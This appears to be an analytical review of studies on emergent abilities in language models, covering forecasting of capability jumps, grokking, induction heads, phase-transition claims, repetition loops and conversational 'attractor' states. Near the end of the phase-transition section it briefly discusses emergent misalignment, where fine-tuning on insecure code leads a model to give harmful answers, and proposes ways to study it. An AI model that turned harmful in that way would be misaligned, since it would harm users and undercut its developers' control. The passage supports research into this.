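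Low average errors are weak evidence that either method can predict a jump. Hu and colleagues' evaluation, for example, includes Pythia models. Even the largest of these scores no better than chance on MMLU, so their curves are flat and easy to predict. The network also needs the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so developers can't use it to predict what a model will do before training starts.

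Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute. They used thousands of models that had received further training, such as practice in following instructions. For each test, they fitted a curve that 98% of the models should fall below at any level of compute. They then checked whether models released in the next few months stayed below it.

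On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more of the new models beat the curve, because developers kept getting better results from the same compute. A compute threshold for mathematics could therefore go out of date within months. A rapid rise in the best published score isn't in itself evidence of emergence with scale, since the newer models may be better trained without being larger. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they tested forecasts for newer models but not for larger ones.

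*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) makes the boldest claim, but it is a single-author preprint that still needs independent replication. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. All 30 developed induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. It appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

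Howe watched for an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known precursor of induction. The head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of training. Howe calibrated the forecasts on 15 runs, then predicted a window of about 300 steps for each of the other 15. The ability appeared within the window every time. Without the signal, a forecaster who knew the full range of arrival times could give only a window of 1,750 steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as accurately but typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

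The signal alone can raise false alarms. Howe built a second language in which looking back one token is useful for other reasons, then trained ten networks that had no way to learn induction. The head still formed in all ten. Requiring an early sign of copying at the same time eliminated the false alarms.

The length of the warning also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Howe found that a ratio worked better than a fixed number of steps. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal did, so a signal at step 5,000 would put induction at about step 5,950. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times in advance, and all five new runs, which used a different learning rate, fell inside it.

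This is a more demanding test than most early-warning signals have faced, but it covers one ability in tiny networks. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Every network that could learn induction did, so the study forecasts when an ability will appear but doesn't show how to predict which of Zhao and colleagues' otherwise identical runs will succeed.

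## Does something inside the model reorganise when an ability appears?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's scoring explanation of the jumps doesn't require a sudden change inside a model. But scoring can't be the whole explanation if some part of the network changes quickly just as the ability appears and researchers can switch the ability on by changing that part. Such a part would also provide an order parameter other than the score, which most claims of a phase transition lack.

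An internal change doesn't necessarily contradict Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument. If the change builds up gradually long before the score moves, a smooth measure of progress existed all along and the testers were using the wrong metric. So when and how gradually the change happens matters as much as whether it happens.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. One network, trained on half of a table, got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right.

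The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, networks trained on between 25% and 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer for each percentage point removed, so going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of examples, accuracy on the seen and unseen parts of the table rises roughly together.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens in a network between fitting its training examples and succeeding on new ones. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon fitted these, but succeeded on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training examples.

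The finished network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σ α_k·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where α_k is a weight and k takes only five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single value of k would leave the network prone to mistakes, because with k = 14 an answer that is 8 too large gets 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five values and equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4.

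This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. This is the kind of summary Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since a few angles predict the answer without the rest of the activations.

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to follow the network through training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies kept (restricted loss) and with only those deleted (excluded loss), and both changed smoothly before accuracy on new sums jumped. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped only in a third stage, after the network had learned the method, as weight decay (which shrinks every parameter slightly at each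 training step) removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds three stages, with weight decay pruning unneeded frequencies.

The sudden jump in the score therefore had a gradual cause here, much as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo would expect. But nobody could have used these two measures to forecast the jump, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network. Weight decay also can't be the only thing that ends the delay before the network generalises. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar setting, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Other researchers have suggested that the training algorithm can sometimes have a similar effect by itself.

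### Induction heads

An induction head provides the copying ability that Howe forecast. This ability depends on two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each token a record of the token before it. Suppose the text contains "Dursleys", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and later reaches "urs" again. The second head attends to the earlier "leys", whose record is "urs", and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

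Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 networks during training. They measured how much a network benefits from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. In networks with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the network typically gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one.

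Induction heads formed in the same window. Because the gap is a difference between two average losses, an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have produced its rise. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss, where the effect of most single skills is too small to see. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the networks became less able to predict the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

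Induction heads and the improvement in using context may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that networks may at this point learn to combine their layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They therefore ran two interventions. First, they changed the design so that a head could match a token by the one before it without help from an earlier layer. One-layer networks, which normally never show the improvement, then showed it, and deeper networks showed it earlier. Second, they removed induction heads from small trained networks. In networks made only of attention layers, this removed almost all the benefit of context.

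This is strong evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small networks. However, the heads form during the same part of training as the improvement, so they can't be used to predict it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) likewise finds that these heads strengthen just as the loss on a simpler task drops. The first head of the pair appears earlier, and Howe used it for the forecasts.

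Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, went further towards explaining the timing. In a minimal version of the task, they proved that training confines the parameters to 19 dimensions and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes this take about four times as long.

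However, induction heads don't explain the jumps in Wei and colleagues' graphs. Models of many sizes, apart from the one-layer networks, went through the change early in training and ended with about the same benefit from context, so the change can't by itself explain why only the large models can add.

### Transplanting attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar change in ordinary language models. The study used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds, and each run had 154 saved checkpoints.

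Baherwani and colleagues tested four abilities, with one prompt for each. The model had to finish a repeated string of numbers, complete a word that had already appeared, continue a numbered list, or identify Mary as the person receiving something in a sentence about John and Mary. A model counted as having an ability if its most probable next token was the right one at the end of training. The researchers then looked for the earliest checkpoint that passed. They had checked that models rarely if ever lost an ability after gaining it, so they could search by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, testing about eight instead of all 154.

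Models of the same size, trained in separate runs, acquired the same ability at quite different times, and some small models never did. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to repeat the string, and larger models did so earlier on average. This extends Zhao and colleagues' finding that success depends on the seed.

The difference in timing could by itself make an ability appear only in large models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an ability typically appears after 200,000 training steps in a small model and 60,000 in a large one. Pythia's training stops at 143,000 steps, so the finished small model would usually lack the ability. A graph of scores against model size would look the same as if the small model could never learn it, even though longer training would usually be enough.

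Baherwani and colleagues then tested what had changed inside the models. Each attention head has a pattern, a table of weights that sets how much each token draws from each earlier token. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint with the ability and saved one head's pattern. They ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, replacing that head's pattern with the saved one. They left the rest of the older model unchanged, including the information the head takes from each token it attends to.

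They did this for one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right answer. They left out heads that had merely come to put more weight on the first token. They then transplanted the patterns of the top 16 heads together, which recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints; transplanting fewer recovered less. In the repetition task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy, as in an induction head.

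This is good evidence that the older model already had most of what it needed but was attending to the wrong tokens. It doesn't show what made the patterns change. A head's attention pattern depends on the vectors that reach it, so the saved pattern includes the effects of all the earlier layers in the newer model. In the repetition task, the saved pattern practically gives the location of the answer, which is all the older model needed if it could already copy whatever token a head attended to.

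The choice of heads also favours a large effect, because Baherwani and colleagues picked the 16 that worked best on that prompt from more than a hundred candidates. When they repeated the ranking with other prompts for the same task in the largest model, two prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads on average, compared with 1 or 2 by chance. In one run they shared only 2. A stricter test would choose the heads on one prompt and transplant them on another. To test whether the ability depends on these patterns, researchers could also put the old patterns into the newer model and see whether it fails.

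Baherwani and colleagues argue that the metric alone doesn't explain the change, because even the probability of the right token rises abruptly. But the softmax turns a steady change in a token's score into an S-shaped change in its probability. If the score of the right token rises steadily from 5 below its only rival to 5 above, its probability goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, and three quarters of that rise happens in the middle two fifths of the score's change. For most of training, the checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is nearly as wide as the whole window in which induction heads form. The patterns may have changed gradually between two checkpoints.

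### Why the right pattern can take so long to find

Nobody knows in advance which tokens a head should attend to in ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks on two artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern is known.

In the first task, the network receives a row of random zeros and ones and must predict a second row. Each digit of the second row depends on a fixed set of digits in the first, and is 1 if that set contains an odd number of ones. If the set is the first, third and fourth digits and the row begins 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is 1. When the rows had 16 digits and each set had three, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, two heads learned the set for one output digit. Networks trained with different random seeds learned the digits in different orders.

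With rows of eight digits, the networks could learn sets of any size. With rows of 16, sets of about half the digits were hardest to learn. With rows of 32, the networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless the set was a single digit or the whole row. The number of possible sets of each size probably explains much of this. A row of 16 has 560 sets of three digits and 12,870 sets of eight, while a row of 32 has about 600 million sets of 16.

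In the second task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, under a rule that the network must infer from the rows so far. The pattern is simple, but the networks took longer to start improving when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps.

Baherwani and colleagues then nudged every head towards the right pattern during training, and the long waits disappeared in both tasks. Networks that had made almost no progress on sets of eight digits in 10,000 steps now learned them in under 1,000, and the wait in the second task fell to about 100 steps whatever the length of the row. This is better evidence about the cause of the delay than the transplants in Pythia, because it comes from changing training itself. But it applies most directly to patterns fixed by position. An induction head has to find a token by its content,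 and may be hard to learn for other reasons.

Results on the artificial tasks also cast doubt on model size as a single control parameter. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Adding layers helped on the second task when there were many possible rules, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed on the first task, where a one-layer network succeeded. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore acquire an ability at very different times.

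### What counts as a phase transition

Even a sudden internal change needn't be a phase transition in the physics sense. Lavie and colleagues derive one in that sense for a network with a single attention head that must output the previous token at every position, which is the first half of what an induction head does.

The derivation describes the head's attention as a mixture of two patterns, attending to every token equally and attending only to the previous token. The order parameter is the amount of previous-token attention, and the control parameter is the number of training sequences, P. With ordinary softmax attention, the most likely state jumps from equal attention to previous-token attention at a critical value of P, which makes this a first-order transition. For long sequences of length L, the critical value grows roughly as L·(ln L)², so increasing the length from 25 tokens to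 100 raises it about eightfold. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and then lets the sequences become infinitely long.

The theory gives a different result for linear attention, a simplified kind without the softmax. The head first begins to attend to all tokens equally, in a second-order transition, and then shifts gradually towards copying. Lavie and colleagues trained finite networks of both kinds with a standard method. The networks behaved as the theory predicted, including where the jump occurred as sequence length and vocabulary size changed.

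Researchers already knew in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, so the theory explains that fact in hindsight. It also makes two new predictions, one about where the jump occurs and the other that linear attention makes the change less sharp. Lavie and colleagues report these predictions together with the experiments that confirm them, but they could easily have been wrong.

They also conclude that the softmax transition gives no warning and is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This holds only for someone who watches the head without using the theory, since their own formula predicts where the jump will come. They compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data, so the conclusion doesn't rule out early signs within a single training run. And even if the copying head arrives without warning, its arrival can signal that induction is coming, as it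 did in Howe's experiments.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses the term much more loosely. It follows a network with 3.6 million parameters as it learns to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with training time as the control parameter. The average length of its correctly spelled words increases from 1.5 to 2.5 characters over training, with a sharp rise at around steps 230 to 250. The variety of misspelled words peaks at about the same time and then collapses. Training runs with five random seeds gave similar results.

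The main order parameter in this study measures how evenly correct words are spread through the text. It is the variance in the number of correct words per 21-word window, divided by the mean. Rare events that occur at random give a ratio close to 1. The ratio for correct words starts near 1 and falls, while the ratio for misspelled words does the opposite. The study interprets this as hidden order replacing randomness.

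Much of this would happen without any hidden order. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words has variance 21q(1 − q) and mean 21q, so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q. This ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the share of correct words rises from a tenth to nine tenths, while the ratio for misspelled words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The measures also come from the same generated text, so they naturally change together. We can learn from them that the network began to write words within a fairly short period, but little about what changed inside it.

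*The Geometry of Thought*, a preprint by Samuel Anderson (2026), uses the term in an even weaker sense. It compares the activations of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they reason. On legal questions, the number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation fell from 501 to 274, while on mathematics it stayed at 501. Two sizes aren't enough to show whether the fall was sudden, and size isn't the only difference, because the models come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

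| Study | Control parameter | Order parameter | Limit | Predicted before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Training time | Strength of induction heads | None | One-layer networks will improve under the changed design |
| Lavie and colleagues | Amount of training data | Amount of the copying pattern | Infinite width, then infinite sequence length | Where the jump comes, and a gradual change with linear attention |
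| *Evidence of Phase Transitions* | Training time | Statistics of the generated words | None | Nothing specific |
| Samuel Anderson | Model size | Geometry of the activations | None | No transition point |

Emergent misalignment would be a useful case for the same questions because it matters for safety. The obvious control parameter is the amount of further training on insecure code or other flawed examples. A good order parameter would be some quantity in the activations that changes before the answers do, since the share of harmful answers is the behaviour that needs explaining. Researchers could test this quantity by setting it back to its earlier value and seeing whether the harmful answers stop. They would also need to define a limit, for instance increasing model size, and check whether the change becomes sharper as models approach it.

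### From small networks to large ones

The evidence for sudden internal changes is strongest in the smallest networks. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove attention heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model across training. They describe their evidence for large models as correlational. The largest model in Baherwani and colleagues' study has 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

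Whether an ability appears suddenly may depend more on the kind of ability than on the size of the model. Repeating a string needs a couple of heads to attend to the right tokens, so gaining one missing pattern can turn failure into success. Writing a working program presumably needs many such pieces. If a model acquires them at different times, its ability could improve gradually even though each piece arrives suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that this is why overall loss falls so smoothly, and Baherwani and colleagues see their own results as support for the idea. A complex ability could still jump if the model already had nearly all the pieces and then acquired the last one.

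Nobody can yet say which account fits GPT-3's ability to add. A transplant would need checkpoints from just before and just after the model learned it, and OpenAI has not published them.

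## Do claims about attractors and phases in generated text predict anything?

Some of these claims make predictions, and the most precise ones concern the simplest behaviour. When a language model gets stuck repeating a sentence, anyone with access to its scores can calculate how likely it is to stop at an untested temperature. Work on repeated paraphrasing predicts a pattern but not its size. Work on chatbots talking to each other mostly records how the conversations went, and the claim that text has phases predicts least. The table applies the six questions from the "goodbye attractor" example to each case.

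| Question | Repetition loops | Repeated paraphrasing | Conversations between models | Temperature phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and time | Text so far, one step per token | Current wording, one step per round | Latest message, one step per turn | Finished texts, no time step |
| Rule | The softmax, with the model's own scores | A request to paraphrase | Run the models and see | None |
| Measured quantity | Chance of leaving the loop | Similarity to the wording two rounds ago | Theme or style of late messages | Repetition, correlations |
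| Forecast for a new condition | Chance of leaving at another temperature | Other reversible tasks will also cycle | Two different models will end up closer together | No number |
| Simpler baseline | The gap never changes | The wording stops changing | Speakers stay on a shared subject | Text changes gradually |
| Refuting result | Loops that last much longer or shorter than forecast | Wording closer to the last round than to the one before it | No return after an interruption | A change that doesn't sharpen in longer texts |

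### The odds of leaving a loop

A model that always writes the most probable next token often ends up repeating itself. Farid gave GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model 40 short openings and let them write 320 tokens from each this way. Each model fell into an exact loop on 37 of the 40. The repeated passage was typically 22 or 23 tokens long, about the length of a sentence.

At any temperature above zero, the model can leave the loop by drawing a different token. Suppose a rival's score is lower than the loop token's score by a gap Δ. Under the softmax, the rival's probability is e^(−Δ/T) times that of the loop token. Adding up all the rivals gives the chance of staying in the loop at that step:

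p = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δ/T))

The text has to stay in the loop at every step of the cycle, so the chance of leaving during one cycle is 1 minus the product of these probabilities. At low temperatures the closest rival matters far more than the others, and the chance of leaving is roughly

r ≈ m·e^(−Δ/T)

where Δ is now the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle and m is the number of rivals at that gap. Suppose there is only one serious rival in the whole cycle and its gap is 2.

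| Temperature | Chance of leaving in one cycle | Cycles before the odds of having left are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5 or 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 38 |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | about 2,100 |

Doubling the gap has nearly the same effect as halving the temperature, because only their ratio matters. Chemists call this formula the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a reaction to the temperature and the energy barrier molecules must cross. Physicists use it for a particle that sits in a valley until random jolts knock it out.

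### What the softmax guarantees

Farid says the law follows "almost directly" from the form of the softmax. The law would hold even for a model with random scores, so confirming it reveals little about language models.

In the published tests, Farid saved the scores from each loop, used them to calculate the chance of leaving at 30 temperatures, and checked that this chance fell with 1/T at the rate set by the smallest gap. The two rates agreed to within 6 or 7% in a typical loop. This agreement shows that one gap dominates when the temperature is low enough, but the test could hardly have refuted the law. Farid also sampled 128 continuations of several loops at two temperatures, and the share still looping matched the calculation to within two standard errors. This second test did forecast the result for a new condition, but it could have failed only if the program had a mistake in it.

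The single-gap version is also inaccurate at the temperatures where loops typically break, around 0.5, because many rival tokens each add a little to the chance of leaving the loop. Counting only the closest rival overestimates the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving, by a median of 37% in GPT-2 and 39% in Pythia.

The softmax does not determine how the gap changes as the loop continues, so measuring that change is informative. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap grew from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Each repetition made the next one more likely, as Jan K had noticed with his simulated coin. The growth then slowed, and a curve that levels off fit best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops. Farid attributes the slowing to the vectors from which the model calculates its scores, which also come to repeat almost exactly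 from one cycle to the next.

Whether a loop can last for ever depends on whether the gap levels off. Suppose the gap starts at 2 and grows by 1 every cycle, with the temperature at 0.5. The chance of leaving the loop is then 1.8% in the first cycle, 0.25% in the second, 0.03% in the third and so on. These chances add up to about 2%, so about 98% of such loops never end. If the gap instead stops growing at 4, the chance stays at 0.03% per cycle and every loop eventually ends, though half of them last more than 2,000 cycles.

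### Longer texts and larger models

With a steady chance r of leaving, a loop has an even chance of surviving N cycles when N·r is about ln 2. Putting in the formula for r and solving for the temperature gives

T½ = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

so the temperature needed to escape falls as the text gets longer, but only in proportion to 1/ln N. Farid's median for GPT-2 falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. For Pythia it falls from 0.62 to 0.37. From four cycles upwards, the formula fits both sets of medians to within 0.02.

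The recorded runs were only 320 tokens long, enough for about 14 cycles of typical length, so they don't test the forecast for very long texts. For longer survival times, Farid assumed that the last recorded cycle would repeat unchanged. This assumption makes r constant, and the slow fall then follows from the algebra. Nobody has checked whether the gap stays level for a thousand cycles. The formula also needs two fitted constants. For GPT-2, the fitted gap is 7.0, while the measured gaps level off at about 4.2, because the constants must also account for the effect of all the other rivals.

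The results for model size are more interesting because they don't follow from the softmax alone. In Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the gap levels off at medians of 3.0, 3.6, 4.5 and 4.8. The temperature at which a loop has an even chance of lasting 16 cycles rises from 0.43 in the smallest model to 0.64 in the largest. For 256 cycles, the values are 0.36, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.53, so the rise may be flattening. The Pythia family includes larger models, and predicting their values from these four would test the theory better than more straight lines on an Arrhenius plot.

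### Why the theory didn't fix repetition

Farid also tried to use the theory to stop GPT-2 repeating itself. When one program detected a loop, it calculated the temperature needed to escape and briefly raised the temperature. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%. However, with or without the program, all the texts that didn't end in a loop were still more repetitive than nearly all human writing.

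Another program deleted the text back to the start of the loop and tried again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed all the exact loops, but 91% of texts were still repetitive. A third program kept adjusting the temperature according to how repetitive and how surprising the text was. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, depending on the settings, compared with 82% when the temperature was fixed at 0.8.

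Farid attributes the trap to the text the model has already written, which it goes on imitating, whereas the programs act on the randomness of the next choice. The definition of the state is also part of the problem, because a model that rewords the same sentence over and over counts as having left the loop under the formula, though a reader would see no improvement. Developers also can't use the formula to predict which prompts will lead to loops, because it needs scores from inside the loop. Farid lists that as an open problem.

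### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A model can also cycle back to earlier wording that it can no longer see. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds, showing them only the latest version each time. The wording cycled even though a sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases.

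Instead it tended to alternate between two versions. For example, in round 7 GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster, a way for a minority of American senators to block a vote, "serves as a safeguard". It changed this to "acts as a protection" in round 8 and back to "serves as a safeguard" in round 9. Wang and colleagues found the pattern in English with eight models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and GPT families, and in Chinese with four.

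They measure the cycle by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2))

Here T_i is the text after round i, and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. If the model alternates perfectly between two versions, τ is 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had a weaker cycle, at 0.60.

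A τ of 1 can't identify a two-step cycle by itself, because a text that stops changing also has a τ of 1. A grid that compares every round with every other is better evidence. In it, even-numbered rounds resemble each other, as do odd-numbered rounds, and the two groups differ. If the wording were drifting gradually, each version would be closest to the one just before it.

The set-up also made cycles more likely than in ordinary use. At each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness.

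They think this happens because paraphrasing is reversible. The original sentence is always an acceptable paraphrase of its paraphrase, so a model that is much more likely to produce certain wordings can alternate between them. Consistent with this, they found that over successive rounds, each version became easier to predict from both the version before it and the version after it.

The explanation makes a prediction about other tasks, which Wang and colleagues tested on whole paragraphs. The table gives their results.

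| Repeated task | τ |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 |
| Clarifying | 0.83 |
| Polishing | 0.86 |
| Making informal text formal | 0.65 |
| Translating there and back | 0.87 |

The prediction did fairly well, but these tasks aren't equally good tests of it. Polished text needs little more polishing, so a high score there could mean that the text had nearly stopped changing. Translation alternates between two languages by design. A control task that can't be undone, such as summarising, would help, because the explanation gives no reason to expect a cycle there.

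The cycle was hard to disturb. It persisted when Wang and colleagues chose one of four differently worded requests at random in each round, and when they switched between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more but did not end the cycle. Wang and colleagues could break it by intervening between rounds. The result with mixed models is the most surprising, since it suggests that models from different developers share many tendencies in wording.

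All of these changes alter the rule. An experimenter could test for an attractor more directly by replacing one version with a human's paraphrase and checking whether the model returns to the same pair. Starting from several human paraphrases of one sentence would show how wide the basin is. If each start led to a different pair, "attractor" would mean only that the model alternates between two versions wherever it starts.

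### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known attractor claim about language models is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests before release. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the text soon turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence, and then to profuse thanks. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it arose without intentional training.

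Later accounts tend to merge these figures. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) write that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression. But Anthropic gives that figure only for talk of consciousness and existence, and says "most" for the spiritual themes.

The evidence that many starting points lead to this state comes from different tests, in which automated auditors gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. The model still drifted into spiritual language within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. One conversation began with plans for a criminal network and ended with references to Buddhism. This is striking, but most of the conversations did not reach that state within 50 turns.

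Anthropic also let the two copies end their conversation. They usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but typically had not reached the spiritual stage. So the end state of the open-ended conversations depends partly on each copy having to answer every message. The farewells in the goodbye example might depend on this too.

Each copy of Claude may be replying with a slightly intensified version of what it has just read. If every turn made the tone 5% more intense, it would be more than four times as intense after 30 turns, which would explain why the conversations escalate. Explaining why they escalate towards spirituality would also require measuring which way Claude leans at the start. Researchers could then predict the end state of a new model's conversations from its first few replies.

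### Do other pairs of models settle down?

Informal experiments from 2026 suggest that different models drift toward different kinds of output. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and refine them endlessly, while two copies of Grok produced strings of mystical jargon. The results were roughly consistent across five opening prompts, but all five were versions of "talk about whatever you like", so the experiments covered very little of any basin of attraction.

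More specific openings gave mixed results. When the experimenter asked two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, they ended up sending each other the same line about how climbing gyms grade their routes. When the instructions also forbade frameworks and protocols, the copies were still discussing climbing in great technical detail at the end of all three runs. OLMo, an open model, had no single characteristic end state.

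Ko and Geiping ran a more systematic study with seven models and 20 controversial topics. Two copies of a model, or two different models, debated a topic for 20 turns, one for and one against. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for that topic, and looked at where the last replies were. Copies of one model started near other models' positions and moved towards a region of their own. The same pattern appeared when the models had no side to argue, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

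They call these regions "attractor-like basins" and say that they use the term "in analogy to dynamical-systems attractors". To measure how separate the regions are, they calculate

S = D / W

where W is the average squared distance of a model's last replies from their own centre, and D is the average squared distance between those replies and the last replies of the nearest other model. The scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping conclude that the regions are separate because every score is above 1.

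That doesn't follow, because S can't be less than 1. By simple algebra, D equals W plus the other model's spread W′ plus the squared distance c² between the two centres, so

S = 1 + (W′ + c²) / W

Suppose two models' last replies lie on a line, with half of each model's replies at −1 and half at 1. The two models are indistinguishable, yet W is 1, D is 2 and S is 2. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. Nemotron's score of 1.50 implies that the centre of the nearest model's region is no further away than about 70% of Nemotron's own typical spread. The regions may still be distinct, since there is plenty of room in 384 dimensions, but the score doesn't show that they are. The graphs that show the conversations moving apart are better evidence.

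### When two different models talk

Ko and Geiping's debates between different models could support a more useful prediction. If each model has its own attractor, someone who knows where each usually ends up might be able to forecast where a debate between the two will go.

Across 17 pairs of models, the two models' last replies were on average 24% closer together when they debated each other than when each debated a copy of itself. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano they were 68% closer, and for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash they were slightly further apart. Some convergence is likely even without attractors, because two speakers in one conversation answer each other, so their last messages tend to share a subject. The debates between copies were separate conversations, which may have gone in different directions.

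Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, on a scale where 0 means it stayed at its own endpoint and 1 means it reached its partner's. Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67. They conclude that Claude Haiku is a strong attractor and that GPT-4.1 nano is easily influenced.

Random variation alone can produce positive values on this scale. In the earlier example of two indistinguishable models, each model's last reply is equally likely to be at −1 or 1 whoever the partner is. Whenever their usual endpoints differ, a model's reply in the mixed debate is equally likely to match its own endpoint or its partner's. The average movement is then 0.5, although neither model has influenced the other. The size of this effect depends on how much a model's last reply varies from run to run. Applying the same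 measure to repeated debates between copies of one model would show how much of the movement is noise.

Even if the models' movement towards the partner is real, it leaves much of their overall movement unexplained. They also moved sideways from the line between the two endpoints, by about 0.8 of the distance between them, which for most models is further than they moved towards the partner. A forecast that placed them on the line would usually be far from their actual position.

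The evidence on conversational habits is easier to interpret. Another language model rated every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more with Claude Haiku than with copies of themselves. This is good evidence that one model's habits affect another's, though the result would be the same if the partners were only answering Claude's remarks about the conversation.

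The most direct test is to interrupt a conversation that has settled into a pattern and measure how often and how quickly it returns to that pattern. None of these studies reports such a test, including Anthropic's account of the self-conversations and Ko and Geiping's main experiments. Repeated runs that end in the same place show that an outcome is reproducible from those starting points, but not that a conversation would return to it after an interruption.

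### Clusters that are attractors in name only

Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, makes a forecast and tests it on new data, but the forecast has little to do with dynamics. Bricknell gave DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection and asked it after each one to describe which part of it felt "most alive". The answers fell into five clusters, which Bricknell tentatively calls attractors.

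A simple statistical model could then predict the cluster from the conversation with a kappa of 0.505, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. For example, if guessing were right 30% of the time, this kappa would mean the model was right about 65% of the time.

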